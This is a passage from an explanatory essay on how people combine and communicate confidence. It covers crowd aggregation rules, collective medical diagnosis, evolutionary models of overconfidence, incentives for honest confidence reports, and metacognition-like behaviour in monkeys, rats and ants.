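Varying difficulty is also a common cause. In the earlier contrast-task example, it made Ruth more likely to be right even though Omar was more confident, so adding their log-odds would have favoured the answer less likely to be correct.

Shared evidence limits the accuracy of even a very large crowd. Suppose the evidence is misleading on one question in five, so that each person is right 30% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest. A very large crowd will get almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy will level off at 80%. Each member is right 62% of the time on average. If 100 members split 70 to 30, someone who used that average and treated their votes as independent would calculate odds of more than 300 million to 1 that the majority is right, when the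 true odds are 4 to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sharing sources makes people's judgments more alike but also gives each person more evidence. A group can keep its members' judgments partly independent by having everyone record an answer before the discussion, as Meyen and colleagues did.

### Why average forecasts are often too cautious

Averaging works well for quantities such as weight. Early in the twentieth century, Francis Galton collected about 800 entries from a livestock fair competition to guess the weight of an ox. Bahrami and colleagues recount that the average was closer to the truth than the winning entry. Some guesses were too high and others too low, so many of the errors cancelled out.

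Averaging probabilities doesn't account for how separate pieces of evidence add up. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each finds evidence that raises her probability of rain to 70%. Their average is 70%. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If they all relied on the same weather report, 70% is correct.

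In most groups, members share some of their evidence but not all of it. Forecasters can allow for this by multiplying the group's average log-odds by a number above 1, which is known as extremizing. In this example, the right multiplier is 1 if the evidence is completely shared and 3 if it is completely independent. A multiplier of 2 would give 84%. The best multiplier depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, and it can usually be estimated only from past forecasts.

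A group that makes its average forecast more extreme should push it away from the forecasters' shared starting point, which may not be 50%. Suppose a river floods one year in ten, and three people with independent evidence each put this year's chance at 30%. Each person's evidence has raised the odds of a flood from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. Applying all three factors to the original odds gives about 6.4:1, or an 86% chance of a flood. Pushing the average away from 50% would instead lower it below 30%.

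### Answers that only a minority knows

A vote can go wrong when most voters start with the same false belief. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for such cases, called "surprisingly popular". Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The group then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Koriat's question about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia can be worked through with made-up numbers. Suppose people initially give Canberra only a 20% chance because Sydney is better known, and that 35% of people would answer "Canberra" if it were the capital, but only 5% would if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, those who answer "Canberra" should be 64% confident and those who answer "Sydney" should be 85% confident. Sydney, the wrong answer, therefore wins a simple majority vote, a confidence-weighted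 vote, and a contest for the single most confident answer.

Nobody knows for certain which city is the capital, so everyone predicts that between 5% and 35% of the group will answer "Canberra". The average prediction is about 15%. The actual share is 35%, which makes "Canberra" more popular than predicted, or "surprisingly popular", so the group chooses it.

This method works whenever an answer is more common if it is true than if it is false. Each person's prediction is a mixture of the share an answer would get if true and the share it would get if false, so the average prediction for the true answer must be lower than the share it actually gets. But people must have a reasonable idea of how others would answer in each case. If they underestimate how many people share a false belief, the method will select that belief.

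Bang and Frith report that this procedure leads to better decisions than majority or confidence-weighted voting. It also requires a different ability than the confidence rules do, because people have to predict what others think as well as answer the question themselves.

Experts can be misled in this way too. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) studied experts who had diagnosed the same cases twice, months apart. When an expert's two diagnoses conflicted, choosing the more confident one improved accuracy on cases that most experts got right and reduced it on cases that most got wrong.

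### Majority, highest confidence or weighted vote?

How these rules compare depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example of twenty questions, Ruth and Omar were both right 75% of the time, but only Ruth's confidence separated her right answers from her wrong ones. The table shows how accurate a group of three people like Ruth, or three like Omar, would be if each member's answers and confidence levels were independent of the other members'. The last column shows the group whose members have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% and report these figures accurately.

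| Rule | Three people like Ruth | Three people like Omar | Unequal members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 84.4% | 84.4% | 79.2% |
| Most confident member | 86.3% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 88.4% | 84.4% | 90.0% |

In a group of three people like Omar, following the most confident person is a poor choice because it ignores two votes and gains nothing. The weighted vote avoids this loss because even one member's most confident vote can't outweigh the other two.

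In one large comparison, doctors seem to be more like Omar. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) used data from 260 British general practitioners who had diagnosed nine written cases and 30 who had diagnosed actors playing patients. Some had diagnostic suggestions from a computer. Without this help, the doctors were right 63% of the time on the written cases and 48% of the time with the actors. The researchers simulated groups of three to nine doctors who had never consulted each other.

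Choosing the most common diagnosis beat both the average doctor and the most confident doctor in all five experimental conditions, and it worked better in larger groups. Following the most confident doctor helped only slightly with the written cases, where confidence was weakly related to accuracy, and not at all with the actors, where the two were unrelated. The doctors rarely gave low ratings, and they may have interpreted the scales of 1 to 8 and 1 to 10 differently. The study did not test log-odds weights, which would have required turning those ratings into probabilities.

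The most common diagnosis is not always more accurate than the average doctor. It was more accurate in eight of the nine written cases, but less accurate in five of the twelve actor cases when the doctors had no computer help. Those five tended to be harder cases. Pooling worked best when the correct diagnosis was the most common one and the doctors who were wrong made different mistakes.

Studies of medical images have found similar benefits. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, single non-experts were right 58.6% of the time and groups of eight 68.5%, about the same as a single expert (68.4%). The researchers treated quick answers as confident ones. Using only those answers improved the accuracy of a single rater but not of a group of eight. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett,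 Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that groups of non-specialists did better than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested whether groups of doctors could outperform their best member, using more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, groups did so only if the doctors were similarly accurate. This held for both majority votes and following the most confident doctor, so the limit resembles the one Bahrami and colleagues found in pairs. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) found the same problem when the people rating spine images differed greatly in accuracy.

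Half the votes may also be the wrong threshold, for instance if a disease is rare, or if missing it is much worse than a false alarm. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested a majority rule and two versions of a quorum rule, in which a woman is called back for more tests once enough radiologists recommend it. All three rules detected more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms.

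The evidence for confidence-weighted votes is better in visual search. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* found that weighting votes by reported confidence was never worse than a simple majority, and was significantly better in groups of two and of four to eight people. Tie-breaking probably explains part of the advantage in even-sized groups, but it can't explain the gains in groups of five and seven.

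### Confidence or a record of past accuracy?

A record of past accuracy gives one number per person, whereas confidence gives one per answer. The record is enough if some people are much better than others but each is about equally reliable on every question. In the group with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the record alone would identify the person to follow. It would also keep the group from being misled by the member who always says "99%".

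Self-reported confidence adds more when people's accuracy varies from question to question and they can tell which of their answers are weak. Three people like Ruth have identical records, so weighting their votes by record can't improve on a simple majority, which is right 84.4% of the time. Weighting their votes by confidence raises the group's accuracy to 88.4%. Confidence is also useful in a new group whose members know nothing about each other's past performance, if they use the confidence scale in roughly the same way.

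Groups can combine the two by replacing each confidence report with the person's past accuracy at that level of confidence. For Omar, both "95%" and "85%" would become 75%. But this takes a lot of data. If someone is right 90% of the time at a given level of confidence, an estimate of that rate from ten answers has a standard error of more than 9 percentage points.

Experience is a poor substitute for a record of past accuracy. In Blanchard and colleagues' study, doctors with more years in practice were no more accurate, and following the most senior one generally made decisions worse.

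How often a member agrees with the others can be a more informative sign of accuracy if their errors are independent and they are usually right. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with a colleague who is right 70% of the time on 66% of two-way questions, while someone who is right 60% of the time will agree with that colleague on only 54%. A group can therefore get some idea of which members are more accurate before it learns any answers. But if most members share a mistaken belief, this method will favour those who hold it.

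## Why would honest confidence evolve if exaggeration pays?

Partners can misread each other's confidence even when both try to be clear, but a different problem arises when one of them gains by sounding surer than he is. If a pair always follows its more confident member, Omar can win every disagreement by saying "I'm certain." Once Ruth notices, she has no reason to listen to his reports. If everyone exaggerates, nobody has a reason to listen to anyone, and the ability to report confidence is useless for coordination. The supra-personal control hypothesis therefore needs something that keeps reports honest enough to be worth believing.

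People tend to overrate themselves. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, describe a survey of a million high-school students in which 70% rated themselves above average as leaders and only 2% below. Natural selection may have left such errors in place because they benefit the people who make them. The survey doesn't show, however, that people overstate how sure they are of a particular answer.

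### A contest that rewards overconfidence

The best-known model of this kind is in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011). Two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that rival gets it. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

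Each player misjudges the rival's strength by an amount e, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. Each also adds a bias, k, to the estimate of their own strength. A positive k means overconfidence, a negative k means underconfidence, and zero means no bias. If a is the player's true advantage in strength and v is the error (either +e or −e), the player claims the prize when

a + k > v

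Suppose that r = 2, c = 1 and e = 0.5, and that the rival is unbiased.

1. An unbiased player who is stronger by 0.2 claims the prize only when the error makes the rival look weaker, which is half the time. The rival also claims it half the time. A claim therefore brings either 2 without a fight or 1 after winning one, which averages 1.5. Since the player claims only half the time, the expected payoff is 0.75.
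2. If the same player has k = 0.5, the claim rule is always satisfied, and the expected payoff doubles to 1.5.
3. An unbiased player who is weaker by 0.7 never claims the prize and gets 0. With k = 0.5, this player claims it half the time, meets a rival who always claims it, and loses every fight. The expected payoff falls to −0.5.

With these numbers, overconfidence changes a player's behaviour in only two ranges. Players who are stronger by less than 0.5 claim more often and gain, while players who are weaker by between 0.5 and 1 start fights they lose. Small differences in strength are more common than large ones, so the gains outweigh the losses. The table gives the average payoff when differences in strength follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

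| | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased player (k = 0) | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Overconfident player (k = 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.66 |

An overconfident player does better than an unbiased one against either kind of rival, so overconfidence spreads. But two overconfident players fight more often than two unbiased players would, so they earn 0.66 each instead of 0.81. If both could see each other's strength perfectly, they would never fight and would average 1.00.

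Which populations are stable depends on the value of the prize relative to the cost of a fight.

| r/c | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident (k = e) |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident (k = e) and underconfident (k = −e) players, or, if e is small enough, a population with no bias |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident (k = −e), or, if e is moderate, a mixture of unbiased and very underconfident (k = −2e) players |

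Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the errors followed a normal distribution instead of taking just two values. Overconfidence evolved when r/c was above about 0.7, and underconfidence evolved below that. A population without bias was stable only exactly at the threshold. The threshold was the same with three players, but it fell to 0.45 when a fight harmed the winner only a fifth as much as the loser. The best bias, in either direction, grew with uncertainty about the rival.

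### False beliefs or bold decisions?

We can also write the claim rule as a − v > −k, where the left side is how much stronger the player would seem without any bias. A player with k = 0.5 who claims whenever she feels stronger therefore behaves exactly like an accurate player who claims unless she seems weaker by at least 0.5. As van Veelen and Nowak point out, evolution could have produced the winning strategy either way, and we can't tell from the model which of them describes people.

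Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, similarly distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not. They consider existing evolutionary accounts of overconfidence incomplete. McKay and Efferson raise a similar objection to error management theory, the more general idea that a bias can be beneficial when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. A smoke alarm, for example, should go off too often, because a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed fire. But a person can take precautions against a fire without believing that one is likely. McKay and Efferson argue that the theory must also assume that something limits people's ability to form accurate beliefs. Otherwise it may reduce to the ordinary advice to weigh probabilities against potential harms.

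*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) defends the idea that selection favoured false beliefs. People often can't keep track of the relevant probabilities and potential losses, and calculating with them takes effort and is prone to error. A bias might be faster and use fewer resources, and it might have required only a small change to existing brain mechanisms. Johnson and Fowler had already shown that their overconfident players make the same choices as someone who performs a much more demanding calculation of risk. These arguments explain why selection might have produced biased beliefs, but they aren't evidence that it did. Jefferson argues that the theory is hard to match with existing data on overconfidence and that some evidence contradicts it.

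Which account is right matters to anyone who relies on confidence reports. A person with a false belief will report too much confidence even when she is trying to be honest, whereas a person who follows a bold rule can compete aggressively for a prize and still tell a partner accurately how weak her evidence is.

### Partners are not rivals

Players in Johnson and Fowler's model never communicate. A player's bias is private, so the rival can't respond to it, and it doesn't help anyone win a fight. Johnson and Fowler designed the model this way to show that overconfidence could be advantageous without any bluffing. The model shows that selection can favour inaccurate self-assessment in contests. It doesn't refute the idea that people share confidence honestly when they cooperate, though honest sharing would be harder if they used the same self-assessment in cooperation.

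Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that require no sacrifice to send and commit nobody to anything. Cheap talk can be honest when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome, because a lie then harms the liar too. Suppose Ruth is 60% sure that the light was on the left, Omar is 80% sure that it was on the right, and each will receive £10 if they search on the correct side. If both are well calibrated and their errors are independent, the odds favour Omar by 4 to 1.5, so he has a 73% chance of being right. Ruth can expect £7.27 if they follow him, but only £2.73 if she exaggerates and they search on the left.

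Suppose that the person whose answer they follow also gets a private reward, such as admiration. Ruth gains by exaggerating if that reward is worth more to her than £4.55, the difference between the two amounts. If Omar were only 65% sure, anything above £1.06 would be enough. The closer the two are in confidence, the smaller the private reward needed to make exaggerating worthwhile.

When interests do coincide, confidence seems to work as a signal. The confidence heuristic is the idea that better-informed people tend to sound surer, and that listeners tend to go along with whoever sounds sure. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested in three experiments whether knowledge leads to confidence and confidence to persuasion. Pairs had to identify a target after discussing it, and the payments gave both members the same interest in being right. Only one member had strong information about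 the target.

The experiments supported the heuristic when the targets were faces and, much more strongly, when they were geometric shapes. In the third experiment, it worked about equally well whether the partners talked face to face or through a computer, so they evidently didn't need tone of voice or posture. The better-informed partner typically suggested an answer first, which may itself have been an important cue.

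These experiments show that people can use confidence to find out who knows more. But the payments removed any conflict of interest, so the experiments don't show whether people would have been as honest if each had wanted their own answer to win.

### What people gain by sounding sure

Outside such experiments, people often care who wins. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) summarize earlier research in which others treated overconfident people as if they were competent. Overconfident people tend to speak first, dominate the conversation and show little deference, much as real experts might. In 2012, Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion and colleagues proposed that people are overconfident partly because it helps them gain status.

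*Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) replicates an earlier study, using methods that reviewers had approved in advance. People with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident about how well they had done compared with others. A difference of one standard deviation in this desire went with 0.19 standard deviations more overconfidence, or 0.31 with another measure of the desire for status. The researchers then put people in a competitive or a cooperative group. Competition made people want status more, and those who wanted it more were more overconfident, but competition had no direct effect on overconfidence. The study therefore found a modest link, but gives only indirect support to the idea that a desire for status causes overconfidence.

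People also adjust how confident they sound according to how much influence they have. In a game that Uri Hertz and colleagues described in 2017, two advisers competed to guide a client's choice between lotteries. Advisers tended to express more confidence when the client was ignoring them, and their confidence also depended partly on how their record compared with their rival's. Their reports therefore reflected their own position as well as the lotteries.

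This kind of exaggeration leaves the speaker's private estimate intact, but Robert Trivers has argued that people may also deceive themselves, because someone who believes his own exaggeration is harder to catch. Van der Weele and Schwardmann, in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, describe an experiment that supports this. People became more confident about their own performance when they could profit by persuading others, and greater confidence made them more persuasive. The experimenters paid people for accurate private estimates, so participants were probably not just pretending to believe what they said.

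Self-deception is a more serious problem for the supra-personal control hypothesis than lying. A liar still has accurate metacognition and can share his real confidence with friends. If the need to persuade others distorts a person's own confidence estimate, they have no accurate estimate to share with anyone.

Competition between speakers can make exaggeration worse. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes a confidence "arms race" in which politicians try to display more confidence than their rivals. Voters who reward confidence choose well only if it goes with competence, and the race weakens the link between the two.

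### Can overconfidence help a group?

The economists Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch suggested in 2001 that a few overconfident people may benefit everyone else. They considered people who decide one after another and can see what others chose, but not why. Suppose each person has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the first two people choose left, a third whose own evidence points right should still choose left, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should also choose left, whatever their own evidence. The group then learns nothing from these later people's evidence and may keep making the same mistake.

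An overconfident third person would trust her own evidence and choose right instead of left. In that situation she would be correct only 30% of the time, compared with 70% if she followed the others. But her choice would reveal her evidence to the people who chose later, which might keep them from copying an earlier mistake.

The third person's overconfidence hurts her and helps the others, so overconfidence could have evolved this way only if something offset her loss, such as competition between groups. The benefit also depends on people being unable to tell each other what they know. If she could say "I saw it on the right, and I'm 70% sure," she could give the others the same information and still choose left herself, so honest confidence reports would serve the group better than overconfidence.

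### The price of being sure and wrong

Exaggeration is less attractive if speakers lose others' trust when they turn out to be wrong. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, propose that "I'm sure" works partly like a promise. A speaker who says it accepts a greater loss of reputation if she misleads someone, which gives the listener a reason to believe her.

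In three of their experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be wrong, they trusted the confident adviser less than the unconfident one. The researchers also compared advisers whom participants had followed for their confidence with advisers whom they had followed for their competence. After bad advice, those followed for their confidence lost more trust, so participants were partly penalizing them for having claimed to be sure.

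This makes accurate metacognition useful to individuals, because someone who can tell her strong answers from her weak ones knows when making the promise is worth the risk.

Tenney and colleagues report similar results from their earlier work. In studies from 2007 onwards, people who read that a witness had been confident but wrong about one memory were less inclined to believe the witness's other confident claims. Confident job applicants were initially more attractive than modest ones, but lost this advantage when they were found to have exaggerated an important skill.

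However, in 2013 Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore found that overconfident group members did not end up with lower status than accurate ones, even after the others had seen their actual performance. Tenney and colleagues suspected this was because group members had mostly shown their confidence through posture and tone of voice, which are easier to disown than a definite claim.

To test this, they asked 444 people to choose between two candidates, one confident and one cautious, as a partner for a task with a cash prize. In the verbal condition, participants read statements such as the confident candidate's claim to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round. In the nonverbal condition, they watched videos of the candidates talking about their backgrounds. The confident one spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one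 looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. A replication with 201 people used a different task. The table shows how many participants chose the confident candidate.

| | Before the scores | After the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, first study | 68% | 40% |
| Nonverbal, first study | 69% | 67% |
| Verbal, replication | 59% | 36% |
| Nonverbal, replication | 69% | 66% |

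The confident candidate lost his advantage when he had put his confidence into words, but kept it when he had only looked and sounded confident. Judging by the ratings behind these choices, the penalty for exaggeration seems to have been only part of the reason. On a six-point scale, the confident candidate's rating fell by 1.59 points in the verbal condition and 1.30 in the nonverbal one, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The cautious candidate's rating didn't fall in the verbal condition, where he had correctly predicted a poor score, but it fell by 0.62 in the nonverbal one. About two-thirds of the difference between the conditions therefore came from how people rated the cautious candidate, so they seem to have rewarded accurate modesty at least as much as they punished false confidence.

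The confident candidate in the video had also made no claim about the task, so it is debatable whether he had exaggerated. In a later experiment, Tenney and colleagues clearly tied nonverbal confidence to a claim that could be proved false, and people did penalize it. Being able to say "I never said I was sure" apparently protects an exaggerator, and a confident manner often makes that possible.

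Listeners don't always accept that excuse. *Commitment and communication* argues that speakers are committed to the relevance of what they communicate, whether or not they put it into words. Its three studies of promises give clear counterexamples to the common view that people are less committed to what they imply than to what they say outright. If so, a person who deliberately creates an impression of certainty may face consequences later, provided listeners can agree on what he meant.

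### When honest reports are stable

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose a speaker can say either "I'm sure" or "I'm not sure", and the extra influence from saying "I'm sure" is worth v. If she is wrong, listeners find out with probability q, and she then loses reputation worth L. If her probability of being right is p, saying "I'm sure" pays when

v > (1 − p)qL

With v = 1 and L = 5, a speaker whose errors are always discovered gains by saying "I'm sure" only if she is more than 80% likely to be right, so a listener learns something useful from hearing it. If only half of all errors are discovered, the threshold falls to 60%. If fewer than 40% are, even someone guessing between two answers gains by saying "I'm sure", and the listener learns nothing from it.

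People who know the answer expect to lose little from this penalty. If all errors are exposed, someone who is 95% likely to be right expects to lose 0.25 by saying "I'm sure", while someone who is guessing expects to lose 2.5. Signals can therefore stay honest even when honest speakers lose little, as long as dishonest speakers expect to lose more.

Numerical reports can also be useful without being strictly honest. For example, a speaker who reports a probability x might receive a penalty equal to the squared gap between x and the outcome, as in the Brier score, but gain influence worth bx.

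1. Her expected penalty minus her gain is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² − bx.
2. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives 2x − 2p − b = 0.
3. Her best report is therefore x = p + b/2.

If b is 0.2, everyone overstates their confidence by 10 percentage points, and a listener who knows this can subtract them. The correction fails only at the top of the scale, where everyone who is at least 90% sure says "100%". Experimenters and AI developers can impose such a scoring rule. In everyday life, b varies between people and situations, and a listener who doesn't know how much a speaker wants to win doesn't know how much to subtract.

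Listeners may also have good reason to believe speakers who often exaggerate. Johnson and colleagues describe the biologist Haven Wiley's work on "adaptive gullibility" in animals, in which being easy to deceive is a stable strategy because ignoring a true signal would be too harmful. If Omar is right only one time in five when he says he's sure someone is in the water, Ruth should still look as long as missing a drowning person is more than four times as bad as a wasted search. His exaggeration can survive because she has reason to act on it even though it is usually wrong.

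Shared interests help, but they may not be enough. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2018) studied a game in which players gain by coordinating. They asked players to sign a voluntary public oath to tell the truth before exchanging cheap talk. Coordination rose by nearly 50%, and the players' messages became significantly more truthful.

Honest confidence is therefore most likely to last when partners share the result of a decision and gain little from winning the argument. When individuals do stand to gain, honesty depends on errors coming to light, listeners remembering who claimed to be sure, and the speaker still needing their trust. A speaker who can keep finding new listeners has much less to lose by exaggerating. Shea and colleagues' rabbit hunters could meet all these conditions, since they soon find out whether the rabbit was there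 and may have to hunt together again the next day.

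## Is sharing confidence what explicit metacognition is for, or only one of its uses?

The rabbit hunters had good reason to be honest about how sure they were, but that doesn't show that the ability to say "I'm sure" evolved for such hunts. A trait's selected function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it, which for the heart is pumping blood. The heart also makes a sound that doctors use to detect disease, but that sound is a by-product and doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

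If explicit metacognition was selected for sharing confidence, then some of our ancestors must have been better than others at reporting how sure they were, and must have passed this ability on through genes or teaching. It must also have spread because it helped them act together. The experiments with pairs show that adults who already have explicit metacognition can use it to make better joint decisions, but they don't test any of these claims about our ancestors. People can also benefit from explicit metacognition when they decide alone. Koriat's participants would have gained a little by comparing their confidence in two answers they gave a week apart.

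The social hypothesis depends on explicit metacognition adding little to what implicit metacognition already does for a person on her own. Suppose, for illustration, that explicit metacognition saves a forager an hour on each joint task and ten minutes on each solitary one, and that she has two joint tasks and twenty solitary ones a week. It saves her two hours a week on joint tasks and three hours and twenty minutes on solitary ones, so the solitary uses would matter more to selection even though each one is minor. But if implicit metacognition would have saved eight of those ten minutes anyway, explicit metacognition adds only forty minutes a week when she is alone, and the joint tasks matter three times as much.

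### Two rival accounts

The more traditional view is that explicit metacognition is for managing one's own thinking. According to *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026), most research on how it develops has assumed this and tested children's judgments in private. The best argument for this view is that explicit metacognition can help people in new situations, before they have made the mistakes that trial-and-error learning requires. Someone who knows that she forgets appointments can set a reminder for a new kind of appointment, while implicit learning would help only after she had missed a few.

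But many animals would benefit from such foresight, so this account doesn't by itself explain why only humans seem to have explicit metacognition. Shea and colleagues point to human cooperation, which goes well beyond that of our closest primate relatives. However, humans are also unusual in their language and long-term planning, and a defender of the solitary account could appeal to either.

Another rival account treats explicit metacognition as a by-product of understanding other people. Carruthers (2009) argues in *How we know our own minds* that we learn about our own beliefs and decisions by applying our capacity for mindreading to ourselves. We do this so quickly and unconsciously that it feels like direct knowledge. Omar would then discover that he is unsure much as Ruth might, for example by noticing that he hesitated. This account fits well with the typists who took the blame for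 errors they hadn't made, since an observer watching the screen would have made the same mistake.

Carruthers makes an exception for perception and mental imagery, which he thinks people can introspect. Omar could therefore know directly that the light looked faint, but not that he believes it was on the right. Confidence in a perceptual decision is hard to classify this way because it is a judgment about a decision but may draw directly on how faint the light looked.

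If Carruthers is right, selection favoured the ability to read other minds, and the ability to report one's own confidence arose as a by-product. People could still have found such reports useful for coordination, and selection could then have improved the ability to make them. The by-product account and the social hypothesis are therefore compatible if they apply to different stages in the evolution of that ability.

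One way to test Carruthers's account is to look for people who have one ability without the other. He rejects claims that schizophrenia and autism provide such cases. Robbins (2009), in *Guilt by dissociation*, replies that a closer look at the clinical and developmental evidence shows his rejection to be premature.

Brain imaging provides another test. Jiang, Wang and Wan (2022), in *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, scanned 28 people as they judged which way a field of dots was moving and rated their own uncertainty. The participants also watched a stranger's trials and estimated how uncertain the stranger was. They could see how hard each trial was and how long the stranger took, but not what the stranger chose. After removing the effects of these two cues, the researchers found that the uncertainty participants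 attributed to the stranger correlated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Participants' own current uncertainty correlated with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex.

This counts against the simplest version of Carruthers's account, in which people read their own uncertainty exactly as they read a stranger's. But the tasks also looked different, because the researchers removed the visual noise when participants watched the stranger so that they wouldn't become uncertain themselves. We also can't infer from separate brain areas today which ability came first. Participants' ratings of their own uncertainty depended more on how long they had taken than on how hard the trial was, which fits Carruthers's view that people interpret their own behaviour. But the same weak evidence could have caused both the slow responses and the uncertainty.

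### Monkeys and rats that act on their own uncertainty

The solitary account loses much of its appeal if animals can already do alone what explicit metacognition supposedly evolved for. The most common test of animal metacognition lets an animal decline a difficult task and take an easier one or a smaller reward, according to *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* In an experiment by Robert Hampton, described in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and had to pick it out again after a delay. On some trials, they could skip the test and get a less attractive food. They skipped more tests after long delays, when their memory was worse, and did well on the tests they chose to take.

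Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on their answers. On each trial, a monkey saw six pictures, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the one that had been among the six. It then chose between two icons, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. The high bet earned a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the low bet always earned a small reward. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors.

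Suppose a high bet earns three pellets if the monkey is right and none if it is wrong, while a low bet always earns one. If the monkey's chance of being right is p, a high bet earns 3p pellets on average, so it is the better choice whenever p is above one third. A monkey therefore does well if a strong memory leads it to bet high and a weak one leads it to bet low. It doesn't need to represent that its memory is strong.

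Rats show similar behaviour when they have to wait for a reward. They wait longest after correct choices on easy trials and give up soonest after wrong choices on easy trials, with hard trials in between. Animals in such experiments are probably not just reacting to how hard the task looks. Shea and colleagues cite studies of monkeys and rats in which behaviour followed brain signals more closely than it followed the stimulus.

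But an internal signal can work like any other cue. An animal that has often failed after a weak signal can learn to skip the test when the signal is weak. In some designs, skipping may also be what the animal does when no other response comes to mind. Experimenters can reduce this second problem by separating the metacognitive choice from the test. They can have the animal make the choice before the test begins or after it has answered (*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*).

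*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that free-ranging monkeys checked for hidden food in ways that depended on what they already knew. Some cut back on unnecessary looking when it took more effort, and others looked more when the food was better, but only one monkey adjusted to both. The monkeys were checking for their own benefit, so at least some solitary monitoring is possible without explicit reports or laboratory training.

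Shea and colleagues' reversed betting test is meant to show whether animals have explicit metacognition too. The rewards would be the same size, but a high bet would now earn three pellets after a wrong answer and nothing after a correct one. A monkey should then bet high only when it is less than two-thirds sure of its answer. One that is 90% sure would earn an average of 0.3 pellets from a high bet and a full pellet from a low one. If a strong memory simply triggers a high bet, the monkey will keep betting high on its best answers and earning less than it could, at least at first.

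The betting experiment by Kornell and colleagues rewarded high bets on correct answers, so it can't settle whether only humans have explicit metacognition. If the rule were reversed to reward low bets on correct answers, an animal might eventually learn it by trial and error, so how quickly it switched would be more informative than whether it did. A person who understood what her confidence meant could switch after one sentence of instruction. If an animal switched within a few trials and then applied the new rule to a different task, that would be a serious problem for the claim that only humans have explicit metacognition.

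### Ants that leave weaker messages when they are likely to be wrong

Monkeys use their uncertainty in their own decisions, but some ants may also communicate theirs to other ants. Foragers of the species *Lasius niger* mark their routes with pheromone, a chemical that other ants follow. In *The Effect of Trail Pheromone and Path Confinement on Learning*, Czaczkes, Weichselgartner and colleagues (2016) had ants from eight colonies learn a maze with two forks. To reach a drop of sugar solution, an ant had to turn left then right, or right then left. The researchers counted how often each ant pressed its abdomen to the ground to leave a mark.

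Ants on their way to the food were less likely to lay pheromone if they were about to take the wrong turn (p = 0.006). On the way home, ants that had made a mistake were more likely to lay it, perhaps because a difficult route needs better marking. Tomer Czaczkes and Jürgen Heinze had found both patterns in 2015, after moving a feeder that ants had learned to visit. The ants therefore seem to mark a route less when their memory of it is unreliable.

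Czaczkes and colleagues call this ability "metamemory-like" and don't think it requires self-reflection. An ant could produce the same pattern by laying more pheromone when the view ahead better matches the view it remembers. Some ants might also be both worse navigators and less inclined to lay pheromone, although the analysis partly allowed for differences between individuals. The study didn't test whether colonies find food faster because unsure ants lay less pheromone.

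If the ants do adjust their trails to their own reliability, animals can share information about reliability without explicit metacognition. The usefulness of sharing it then can't by itself explain why humans have explicit metacognition. Shea and colleagues also need to claim that humans cooperate on new tasks and with changing partners, for which a fixed link between memory and signal is too rigid. They list how human group decisions differ from those of ants and bees among the open questions.

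Ants have difficulty correcting a trail, and a more flexible system could make correction easier. *Combining social and private information* reports that when a marked trail leads to no food, ants don't lay more pheromone on the alternative branches. It is still unclear whether they have a chemical signal for "stop". Omar, by contrast, can say, "Forget what I told you, I was looking at a reflection." He can also explain why he was unsure, which helps Ruth decide whether to trust his next report.

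### Infants who ask for help

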